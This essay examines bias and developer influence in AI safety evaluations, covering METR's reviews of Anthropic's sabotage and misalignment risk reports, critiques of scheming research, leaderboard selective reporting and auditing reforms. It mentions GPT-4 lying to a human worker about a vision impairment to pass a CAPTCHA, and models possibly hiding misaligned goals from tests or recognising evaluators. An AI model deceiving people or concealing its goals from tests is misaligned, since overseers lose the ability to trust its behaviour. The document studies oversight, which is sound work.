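In *White hat bias*, Cope and Allison (2010) describe a different bias, one that serves what people see as righteous ends. Their main example was research on sugary drinks and obesity. Two trials had tried to get young people to drink less of these drinks, and neither had found a clear effect on average body mass index. About two-thirds of the papers citing one trial, and more than four-fifths of those citing the other, made the evidence sound stronger than it was. Cope and Allison also found signs that researchers without industry funding were leaving weak results unpublished, but no such signs among industry-funded studies.

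The article on white hat bias disclosed that Allison had received money from food and drink companies, which is the more familiar kind of conflict of interest. But readers can check the citations, so this finding depends less on trust than most.

White hat bias probably applies more to people who use AI evaluations than to those who carry them out. A campaigner or journalist may turn "the model did this in 1% of runs, after we removed its safeguards" into "the model does this". METR's account of its Frontier Risk Report describes the opposite habit in editing, which was to drop some marginal claims that were unflattering to companies.

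### *Lessons from a Chimp*

The best-known criticism of alarming results, *Lessons from a Chimp* (2025), came from inside the field. Christopher Summerfield of UK AISI wrote it with eleven co-authors, most of them colleagues there. The paper compares research on AI scheming, meaning the covert pursuit of goals that a model's developers and users don't share, with attempts in the 1960s and 1970s to teach apes sign language. The ape researchers had lived with the animals, wanted them to talk, and relied heavily on striking anecdotes. The psychologist Herbert Terrace studied video of his own chimpanzee, Nim Chimpsky, and concluded that much of the signing copied what the trainers had just signed.

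Summerfield and colleagues saw similar weaknesses in scheming research. Researchers relied on anecdotes, often left out control conditions, had no agreed theory of what would count as scheming, and used words such as "pretend" or "want" that assume an answer to the question under study. Summerfield and colleagues also saw a risk of groupthink, because much of the work came from a small, closely connected group of people who already expected very powerful AI soon.

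In 2023 ARC Evals, which later became METR, tested an early version of GPT-4 that told a human worker it had a vision impairment so that the worker would solve a CAPTCHA, a puzzle meant to keep out bots. The model did lie, and its written reasoning said it should not reveal that it was a robot, but the researchers had been prompting it and carrying out its actions for it. The test did not show how often GPT-4 would lie, or whether it would do so without that help. People still retold it as a machine deciding to lie to get onto the internet.

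One case is enough to prove that a behaviour can happen, even without a control group, and this is a common defence of such demonstrations. But one case doesn't show how likely the behaviour is in ordinary use, and headlines tend to confuse the two claims. Leicht describes how worried readers of a result notice that the model did something dangerous, while sceptical readers of the same result notice that somebody prompted it to.

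UK AISI's later investigation of Mythos 5 included the comparisons and controlled conditions that Summerfield and colleagues found missing elsewhere, and its result for that model was still alarming. Several other models in the investigation scored zero or close to it, and a group determined to find danger everywhere would be unlikely to publish those scores so prominently.

Weak methods can also make a model look too safe. METR's *Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report* (2026) criticises Anthropic for not giving even a rough idea of how much misbehaviour would count as evidence of dangerous goals. Without such a threshold, a company can dismiss each bad result as too minor to matter, and an evaluator can treat any bad result as a warning.

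### METR's reviews of Anthropic

METR's reviews of Anthropic's risk assessments are the longest published series in which one evaluator judges one developer's safety claims, so they are a good place to look for bias. The table covers the four reviews that METR published between October 2025 and October 2026.

| Review | METR's verdict on the risk | METR's view of Anthropic's case | What else supported the verdict |
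|---|---|---|---|
| October 2025, sabotage by Opus 4 and 4.1 | Low | Rigorous enough overall, with three significant issues | Experience with earlier models, limited capabilities |
| March 2026, sabotage by Opus 4.6 | Very low but not negligible | Several supporting claims weak | Weeks of public use without major incidents |
| May 2026, automated research by Opus 4.6 | Very low | Inadequate | METR's own tests, no public reports of automation |
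| October 2026, misalignment in models up to July | Low | "Far from adequate" for confidently ruling out misalignment | Limited capabilities |

In two reviews, METR agreed with Anthropic's overall conclusion, but it was more critical of the supporting argument in the second. In its *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025), METR agreed with 14 of 16 claims, mostly agreed with the other two, and found significant problems with the reasoning behind three. In March 2026 it agreed with nine of 15 claims and mostly agreed with five. It was uncertain about the remaining claim, that Opus 4.6 was very unlikely to be able to hide misaligned goals from Anthropic's tests. It found significant problems with the reasoning behind eight of the 15.

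One could read the record as a sign of leniency, because whenever Anthropic's evidence fell short, METR found other grounds for the same conclusion. In March, METR wrote that it would have been less confident if Opus 4.6 had not already been in public use for weeks without major incidents or dramatic new abilities. That is sensible evidence to use, but it was not available when Anthropic was deciding whether to release the model. A reviewer who relies on such evidence for a more capable model might discover a mistake only through the harm it caused.

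The May review is the strongest evidence against a bias towards alarm. After finding Anthropic's own evidence inadequate, METR could have stopped and published a damning verdict, but it also included later evidence in Anthropic's favour.

Revisions before publication are harder to interpret. An earlier version of the October 2025 review listed 17 minor and six significant issues, and the published version listed nine minor and three significant ones. METR says Anthropic had dealt with many of the problems by changing its report or answering questions, and that some of the remaining issues were new. A useful review should resolve problems this way, but the list would also get shorter if several rounds of friendly discussion had made the reviewer less willing to object. It is impossible to tell the two apart from the counts alone.

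Private answers created a similar ambiguity in March. Anthropic answered more than two dozen questions, and some answers led METR to drop an objection or treat it as less serious. A company has more reason to supply facts that weaken an objection than facts that strengthen it, so such exchanges could gradually favour the developer even if every answer is true. But Anthropic also volunteered some unflattering facts. It told METR that an automated check for dangerous incentives in training had failed to run on 4% of the training environments. It also said that an experiment on the model's ability to carry out hidden tasks had methodological problems and probably overstated that ability, which left METR slightly less worried about the ability and slightly more worried that other experiments had undetected errors.

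Jurkovic and colleagues had less evidence for their October 2026 review, which was lightweight and based only on Anthropic's internal report. Anthropic could also have vetoed the review. They still wrote that they were not confident Anthropic's methods would detect a higher level of risk, and that examples missing from the public version made Anthropic's monitoring look weaker than the public evidence did. Evaluators afraid of upsetting Anthropic would probably have left those points out.

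METR's rating moved from "very low" in the spring to "low" in October. Anthropic had already made the same change in August, as *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* notes. Both may have been responding to the same more capable models. A reviewer who starts from the company's rating may also tend to stay close to it.

Four agreements in a row are weak evidence about METR's general willingness to disagree. If METR disagreed with a company's overall conclusion in half of all reviews, it would still agree four times in a row about 6% of the time. The 6% figure applies to independent reviews, but these four all concerned one developer, two covered the same model, and METR drew on what it had learned in earlier ones.

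More reviews of the same kind would not show which way any bias runs. If the risk from these models really was low, an accurate reviewer and one that always agreed with Anthropic would have reached identical verdicts. They would differ only on a high-risk model, and as far as anyone knows, the series has not included one. The record does make a strong tilt towards alarm unlikely, at least in METR's overall verdicts, because an evaluator with that tilt would probably have disagreed by now. It is much weaker evidence against a tilt towards reassurance. METR came closest to disagreeing in November, this time after months of access to internal data, when it again rated the risk low but thought Anthropic's models might already have crossed the company's early warning threshold.

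## Measuring and limiting developer influence on AI evaluations

Neither METR's reviews nor the drug-trial figures can show whether Anthropic's involvement changed the reviews' verdicts. Computing research offers some more direct evidence of industry influence, but none of it measures bias in safety evaluations. Most of it shows who has ties to companies, and some shows how companies select results.

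### Industry ties in computing research

Bosten and Kleinberg (2025), in *Conflicts of Interest in Published NLP Research 2000-2024*, examined 58,687 papers on language processing, the field that chatbots came from. They classified authors' affiliations using lists of company names and corporate abbreviations. About 28% of the papers had at least one author from industry, rising to more than a third in 2024. At one of the top conferences, the share was 35% over the whole period, compared with 18% at workshops. The field's main association did not require authors to declare conflicts of interest at its conferences, although they had to in journals.

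Bosten and Kleinberg count every company affiliation as a conflict of interest, whether or not it affected the work. A paper in which company researchers expose a flaw in their own product counts the same as one that presents the product favorably. *Big Tech-Funded AI Papers Have Higher Citation Impact* (Gnewuch, 2025) has a similar limit. Among the roughly 49,800 papers it covers from ten AI conferences, industry-funded papers had growing influence and were more inward-looking in their citations, but neither finding shows that their results were wrong.

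Research on social media comes closer to the problem of undisclosed ties. Bak-Coleman, West and colleagues (2026), in *Industry Influence in High-Profile Social Media Research*, collected 295 papers from *Science*, *Nature*, *PNAS* and related journals. They searched public records for funding, collaboration or employment that linked the 1,210 authors to Meta, Google, Microsoft or X within the period covered by each journal's disclosure rules. They found ties for 49% of the papers, but a reader could have identified them from the paper itself in only 20%. Of the 227 papers that declared no competing interests, 42% had a tie.

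The true share is probably higher. The researchers compared the public records with CVs that some journal editors had posted, and the records included only 14% of the years in which a company had funded an editor.

Anyone could repeat this exercise for AI evaluators by comparing their disclosures with CVs, grant lists and past co-authors. It would show how far readers can rely on checklists such as AEF-1, which evaluators fill in themselves.

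### Industrial selection

Two patterns in the social media data fit industrial selection, in which a company supports researchers whose honest work already suits it. Support was concentrated, with a tenth of the authors receiving 79% of the years of funding or collaboration. Papers with industry ties were also unusually common in research on why people share misinformation and unusually rare in research on how platforms behave. A company that wants the public to blame users rather than its product might well support the first kind of research.

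The data don't prove that companies caused this. Researchers who run experiments on users may need more help from platforms than those who study networks. Bak-Coleman and colleagues (2025) give a clearer case from cardiology, where drug companies supported scientists whose methods tended to make drugs for irregular heartbeats look safe and effective. Those scientists often became prominent because of the funding.

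AI developers could have the same effect on evaluators without asking anyone to soften a finding. Suppose half of all evaluators use demanding methods and reach an alarming conclusion 40% of the time, while the other half are more lenient and do so 10% of the time. A developer picks an evaluator at random, rehires it after each reassuring report, and picks again at random after each alarming one. In the long run, the lenient evaluators would do 80% of the work, and the share of alarming reports would fall from 25% to 16%, even though every report would still give the evaluator's honest opinion.

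### Choosing the best score on a leaderboard

The best-documented case of selective reporting in AI testing involves a popularity contest. On Chatbot Arena, a public website, users type a request, see answers from two unnamed models and vote for the better one. A statistical method called the Bradley-Terry model converts the votes into scores. If two models have scores S₁ and S₂, the chance that the first wins a vote is:

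P = 1 ÷ (1 + 10^((S₂ − S₁)/400))

A lead of 38 points means winning about 55% of the time. Small leads matter commercially because developers advertise their place in the ranking.

In *The Leaderboard Illusion*, Singh, Nan and colleagues (2025) analysed about two million votes on Chatbot Arena, covering 243 models from 42 providers. They found that some companies tested many unreleased versions under false names and could publish only the best one's score. Meta had 27 such versions on the site shortly before it released Llama 4. Google had ten over the three months in which the researchers sampled votes, and academic laboratories had none.

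Reporting only the highest score among several versions of a model raises the reported score even when the versions are equally good. Each score is the model's true level plus some random error, and the highest of several scores is likely to include an error in the model's favor. Singh and colleagues demonstrated this by entering the same model twice under different names. The copies scored 1052 and 1069, and four other models ranked between them.

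Arena, the organisation that runs the site, correctly replied that the margins of error overlap. Two identical models would differ by 17 points or more about a quarter of the time. But a developer that publishes only the higher score biases the result upward. If each score has a standard error of about 11 points, as these two did, the highest score among 27 identical versions would on average be about 22 points too high.

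The size of the advantage is in dispute. Singh and colleagues give inconsistent figures from their simulation, with a gain of about 100 points from ten versions in one passage and about 50 points from twenty in another. Arena says these numbers depend on an arbitrary assumption about how much the versions vary. It estimates a gain of about 11 points after 50 versions and 3,000 votes, which shrinks towards zero as new votes arrive. Both sides have an interest in the answer, since eight of the thirteen researchers worked at Cohere, which enters its own models on the leaderboard, and Arena works closely with the developers it ranks.

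Arena's *Live and Community-Driven LLM Evaluation* (2026) sets out the policy as of April. Developers may still privately test several unreleased versions, but if they later release a model they tested, Arena marks its score as preliminary until enough new votes come in. New votes remove the part of the score that was due to luck, but not the advantage of having tried many versions and kept the one voters liked best, though Arena regards this advantage as a real improvement in the model.

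A developer could use the same method on a safety test by running ten snapshots through its own tests for misbehaviour and giving the outside evaluator the one that did best. If the snapshots were equally safe and the best score was due to luck, the evaluator's fresh test would correct the error, as new votes do on the leaderboard. If the chosen snapshot was instead just better at passing that type of test, a fresh test of the same type would not reveal the problem. Outsiders could estimate that Meta had tested 27 versions because the leaderboard was public, but they cannot count the snapshots a developer tests internally.

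### Four studies that could detect bias

Researchers could look for developer influence without a large set of comparable evaluations. Each of the four designs in the table examines a different stage at which bias could enter.

| Design | What it needs | Bias it would detect | Bias it would miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two evaluators test the same snapshot under different access terms | A preserved snapshot and a developer willing to vary its terms | Effects of the terms on testing and reporting | The developer's choice of snapshot |
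| A second team re-analyses stored transcripts without knowing the first verdict | Complete transcripts with identifying details removed | Lenient scoring and interpretation | Tests that nobody ran |
| The parties register predictions before testing | A dated record that nobody can alter | Moved thresholds and dropped results | Private tests before registration |
| A third party compares private and public reports | Someone allowed to read both | Findings lost or softened before publication | Evidence that never reached the private report |

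When two evaluators test the same snapshot of a model, the developer might have the right to approve the text of only one report. A difference between the reports could then come from the approval right or from the evaluators themselves. Swapping the evaluators' terms for a second model separates these two explanations.

For example, evaluators A and B could each rate the danger of two models from 0 to 100, with A working under the approval right only on the first model and B only on the second. A rates the first model 40 and the second 60, while B rates both 55. The rating given without the approval right is therefore higher by 15 points on the first model and by 5 on the second. The average difference, 10 points, is the estimated effect of the approval right. Each difference is 5 points away from that average because B is a slightly harsher judge than A.

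One swap would prove little, since either evaluator's result could be unusual by chance, and detecting a bias as small as the average in drug trials would take dozens of swaps. Both evaluators might also be lenient in the hope of future invitations from the developer, and the comparison would miss any bias they shared. The Council on Foreign Relations has published a proposal for AI companies to pay for shared testing tools, so that results from different evaluators are comparable. Shared tools would make the swap more precise, but a flaw in them would affect both evaluators equally.

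**Blind re-analysis.** Transcripts record everything a model did in a test, whereas a doctor's notes only summarise a patient's condition. An evaluator can store the transcripts and have another team score them months later. The second team shouldn't know the first verdict or, if possible, which company made the model. Hiding the company may be difficult because a model's output often includes its name and has a recognisable style.

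Researchers should look at the direction of disagreements between the two teams, because disagreement alone would not be evidence of bias. *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* cites research in the social and behavioural sciences in which only about a third of re-analyses closely matched the original results. Suppose the second team disagrees with the first on 30 of 100 transcripts. If the first team was more lenient in 24 of the 30, chance would produce a split at least that uneven only about once in 700 times. If it was more lenient in 20, chance would produce a split at least that uneven about one time in ten.

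This design would work for a single evaluation, because it counts transcripts instead of evaluations. But one evaluator's lenient scoring of one model is little evidence of how evaluators behave in general. The leniency could also come from an honest difference in standards, so researchers would want to check whether the same team was equally lenient with models from developers it had no relationship with.

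Before testing, the evaluator would register its tests, the results it would consider alarming, and the result it thought the developer would prefer. Recording the developer's likely preference would keep biases in opposite directions from cancelling out. The predictions could start from the developer's own safety claims. Apollo Research's *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026) already proposes that evaluators try to verify or falsify such claims.

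The Meta election studies show how registration can fail. The researchers registered their plans, but one of the papers disclosed about three dozen departures from its plan. Readers learned only after publication that Meta had introduced 63 temporary measures against harmful content during the study. Bak-Coleman and colleagues compare this to fitting air filters to a factory only while someone measures its pollution.

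They also point out that a company can look at its own data before it agrees to register anything. An AI developer could easily do this by running the evaluator's tests in advance. A useful record would therefore have to include the developer's statement of which tests it had already run and on which snapshots, and someone would have to be able to check that statement against the developer's logs.

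Private reports can be compared with public ones, as Turner and colleagues did for antidepressants, and some of the documents needed to do this for AI already exist. A reader with access to METR's private company reports could list every finding, mark each as favourable or unfavourable to the company, and check whether it appears in the public Frontier Risk Report.

If 28 of 40 favourable findings survived and only 16 of 40 unfavourable ones did, the difference would arise by chance less than 1% of the time. It could still have an innocent explanation, because a flaw in a company's security is both unfavourable and dangerous to publish. To rule this out, the reader would have to compare findings of similar sensitivity. A study of the companies' influence would also need their permission for access, unless a government auditor with legal powers carried it out.

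### Pollution auditors in Gujarat

Auditing is a closer comparison for AI evaluation than drug trials are, because an audited company opens its records to an outsider whom it usually chooses and pays. CalMatters' *‘Evaluators’ are supposed to keep AI from killing us all. No pressure* (2026) describes AI evaluators as people who audit systems "on behalf of the companies that create them". Economists have also run a large experiment on the effects of changing auditors' terms.

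Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013) worked with the environmental regulator of Gujarat, India, for *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*. State rules required highly polluting factories to hire private auditors, who visited three times a year and reported the factory's emissions to the regulator. The rules had sensible safeguards: auditors needed certification, could lose it for inaccurate reports, and couldn't audit the same factory for more than three years in a row.

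The experiment covered 473 factories. The researchers randomly put about half of them under a new system, which had four parts:

- The researchers assigned each factory an auditor at random.
- A central fund paid the auditor a fixed fee of 45,000 rupees. Factories under the old system reported paying about 24,000 on average, which was less than a proper audit typically cost.
- Engineers from independent colleges made unannounced visits to repeat a random 20% of the auditors' readings (back-checks).
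- In the second year, the more accurate auditors earned more, with fees ranging from 35,000 to 52,500 rupees.

Late in the second year, the engineers also visited a sample of factories under the old system, without warning the auditors. The auditors had reported that 7% of these factories exceeded the legal limit for airborne particles, but the engineers found that 59% did. Many of the auditors' readings were just below the limit, where they would attract little attention. Across all pollutants, 29% of readings under the old system falsely showed that a factory complied.

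The new system reduced false reports of compliance by 23 percentage points, or about 80%. About six months after the last audits, average pollution was also 0.21 standard deviations lower at factories under the new system, mostly because of reductions at the dirtiest ones.

Some auditors worked under both systems at the same time, and they reported more honestly under the new terms. The improvement therefore did not come from replacing dishonest auditors with honest ones. This is encouraging for AI, where the same few organisations would probably do the evaluations under any rules.

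The researchers introduced all four parts together, so the experiment can't show which of them mattered most. Duflo and colleagues argue that the parts support each other. For example, if factories could still choose their auditors, auditors known for leniency would keep getting business despite the back-checks. They also have weaker, non-experimental evidence that paying for accuracy helped in its own right.

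The 29% figure should not be applied to AI evaluators. Gujarat's auditors often charged less than it would have cost to take the readings, which suggests that some of them made the numbers up. Nobody has produced evidence of anything similar at METR or Apollo Research. The experiment is much better evidence about remedies than about how much bias to expect.

### Applying the Gujarat reforms to AI

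Assigning evaluators to developers would deal with industrial selection directly. In the example above, demanding evaluators would keep half of the work, because the developer could no longer replace them. According to The Decoder, Anthropic has proposed rules that would require large developers to hire an evaluator with no financial ties to them, with a rating and assignment system to prevent "evaluator shopping". Assignment needs a reasonably large pool of capable evaluators, which doesn't yet exist for specialised work such as testing whether models subvert their developers. An assigned evaluator would still need the company's staff to cooperate.

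Santeri Koivula and Alejandro Tlaie proposed in Tech Policy Press that evaluators be paid from a common fund. Leading AI companies would each contribute about 0.05% of their capital spending on general-purpose AI, or roughly $10 million to $50 million a year at 2025 levels. The fund would choose and pay the evaluators, who would have to move on from a company after a set period. This would matter most for evaluators that charge fees, such as Apollo Research. METR takes no fees and depends on developers mainly for access, which the fund would not change.

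Some American legislators have proposed systems closer to Gujarat's old one, under which AI developers would typically choose and pay the organisation that certifies them. AI Frontiers' *Don’t Let AI Developers Hire Their Own Referees* describes plans for "independent verification organizations", private bodies licensed by the government to check developers. The FRONTIER Act, as introduced in the House in July 2026, would require the largest developers to hire them. Connecticut has passed a law allowing a pilot with up to five. A licence can discourage misconduct, but it did not prevent it among Gujarat's auditors, who were also licensed.

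The article recommends compulsory liability insurance instead. An insurer that underestimates a developer's risk loses its own money, so it has a reason to want an accurate assessment. This works well for losses that an insurer can pay, but it would work much less well for the catastrophes that worry AI evaluators most. No insurer could cover those, and an insurer has little reason to care about losses beyond what it can pay. Koivula and Tlaie acknowledge the related problem that AI risks could be systemic and global.

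Back-checks may be the easiest of the reforms to copy. An independent team could repeat a random fifth of an evaluator's tests on the same preserved snapshot, which would discourage careless work and measure how often it happened. Sampling individual tests would be better than sampling whole evaluations, because a fifth of METR's fifteen published evaluations is only three.

Back-checks would suit tests of capabilities and safeguards much better than judgments of overall risk. An engineer in Gujarat could measure what was coming out of a chimney, and a second evaluator can check whether a model solved a programming task or whether a filter blocked a request, but no instrument can measure the true probability of a catastrophe. Even in tests, two teams might get the same wrong answer if the model recognised both of them.

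The Gujarat factories also had a reason to act on honest reports. In the year before the experiment, the regulator had cut off water or electricity to about a tenth of them. Honest AI evaluations may do less to make models safer if developers face no comparable penalty for a bad result.

### Bank supervisors and nuclear inspectors

In 2026, several people proposed overseeing AI with models from other industries. Anthropic looked to banks, and so did the policy writer Dean Ball, who likens licensed private verifiers to bank supervision, according to AI Frontiers. A Lawfare podcast reports that Sam Altman called for international oversight modelled on nuclear governance, while the chief executive of Google DeepMind preferred something like FINRA, the body through which American stockbrokers regulate themselves.

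Bank supervisors have a legal right to be inside a bank, and they can also demand its records and order it to change its practices. METR has no such powers over Anthropic.

The comparison also helps to separate payment from control. The Office of the Comptroller of the Currency, which supervises America's national banks, gets most of its budget from mandatory fees on those banks. Nuclear operators similarly pay for much of the work of the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission. These payments give banks and operators little influence over an individual inspector, because they can't withhold the money after a bad report. METR, by contrast, takes no payment from developers but depends on access that they can withdraw.

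Banks still have some choice of supervisor, because a national bank can switch to a state charter. Supervision also depends on resources. According to Risk.net's *Rising reliance on internal auditors spooks regulators and industry*, the US agencies are cutting staff and narrowing what they examine, and risk managers fear that supervisors will rely too much on the banks' own auditors.

Bank supervision is also a poor model for informing the public, because supervisors keep examination reports and ratings of individual banks confidential, partly to avoid causing bank runs. An AI evaluator that followed this practice could still force a company to fix a problem, but outsiders would learn less than they do from METR's redacted reports.

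The nuclear comparison covers two different arrangements. In the United States, the Nuclear Regulatory Commission stations inspectors at operating power plants and can order a plant to shut down. International Atomic Energy Agency inspectors enter a country under agreements that its government has signed. Governments can break or leave those agreements, as North Korea did when it expelled the agency's inspectors in 2002. Altman proposed the international kind, which is closer to the position of today's AI evaluators. Inspectors expelled by a country can at least report a treaty breach, though.

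Nuclear inspectors can also compare the amount of uranium or plutonium a country declares with the amount they measure, and a shortfall is a warning. AI evaluators have no declared inventory to check, because developers don't have to list the model snapshots they have trained or the tests they have run on them.

Writers on AI policy have suggested ways to close the gap in legal powers. Leicht wants the US government to strengthen outside evaluators and secure their access to developers. *Who Should Develop Which AI Evaluations?*, by Thurnherr, Trager and colleagues, describes a study of auditing in nine other cases. The study found that public bodies or auditors they appointed tended to do more of the work where risks were high and information was sensitive. Too much public involvement could make the system less efficient. The state laws that take effect in 2027 and 2028 will give officials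 more information about AI developers, but they don't give METR or Apollo Research a right of entry.

Government evaluators would have interests of their own. An article from the Foundation for American Innovation notes that the executive branch has good reason to look for models that secretly favour their developer or a foreign power, but no reason to look for models that secretly favour the executive branch itself. Developers depend on that branch commercially, so they might not want to look for those models either. For that kind of test, an evaluator funded by private donors might be more independent than a government inspector with full legal powers.
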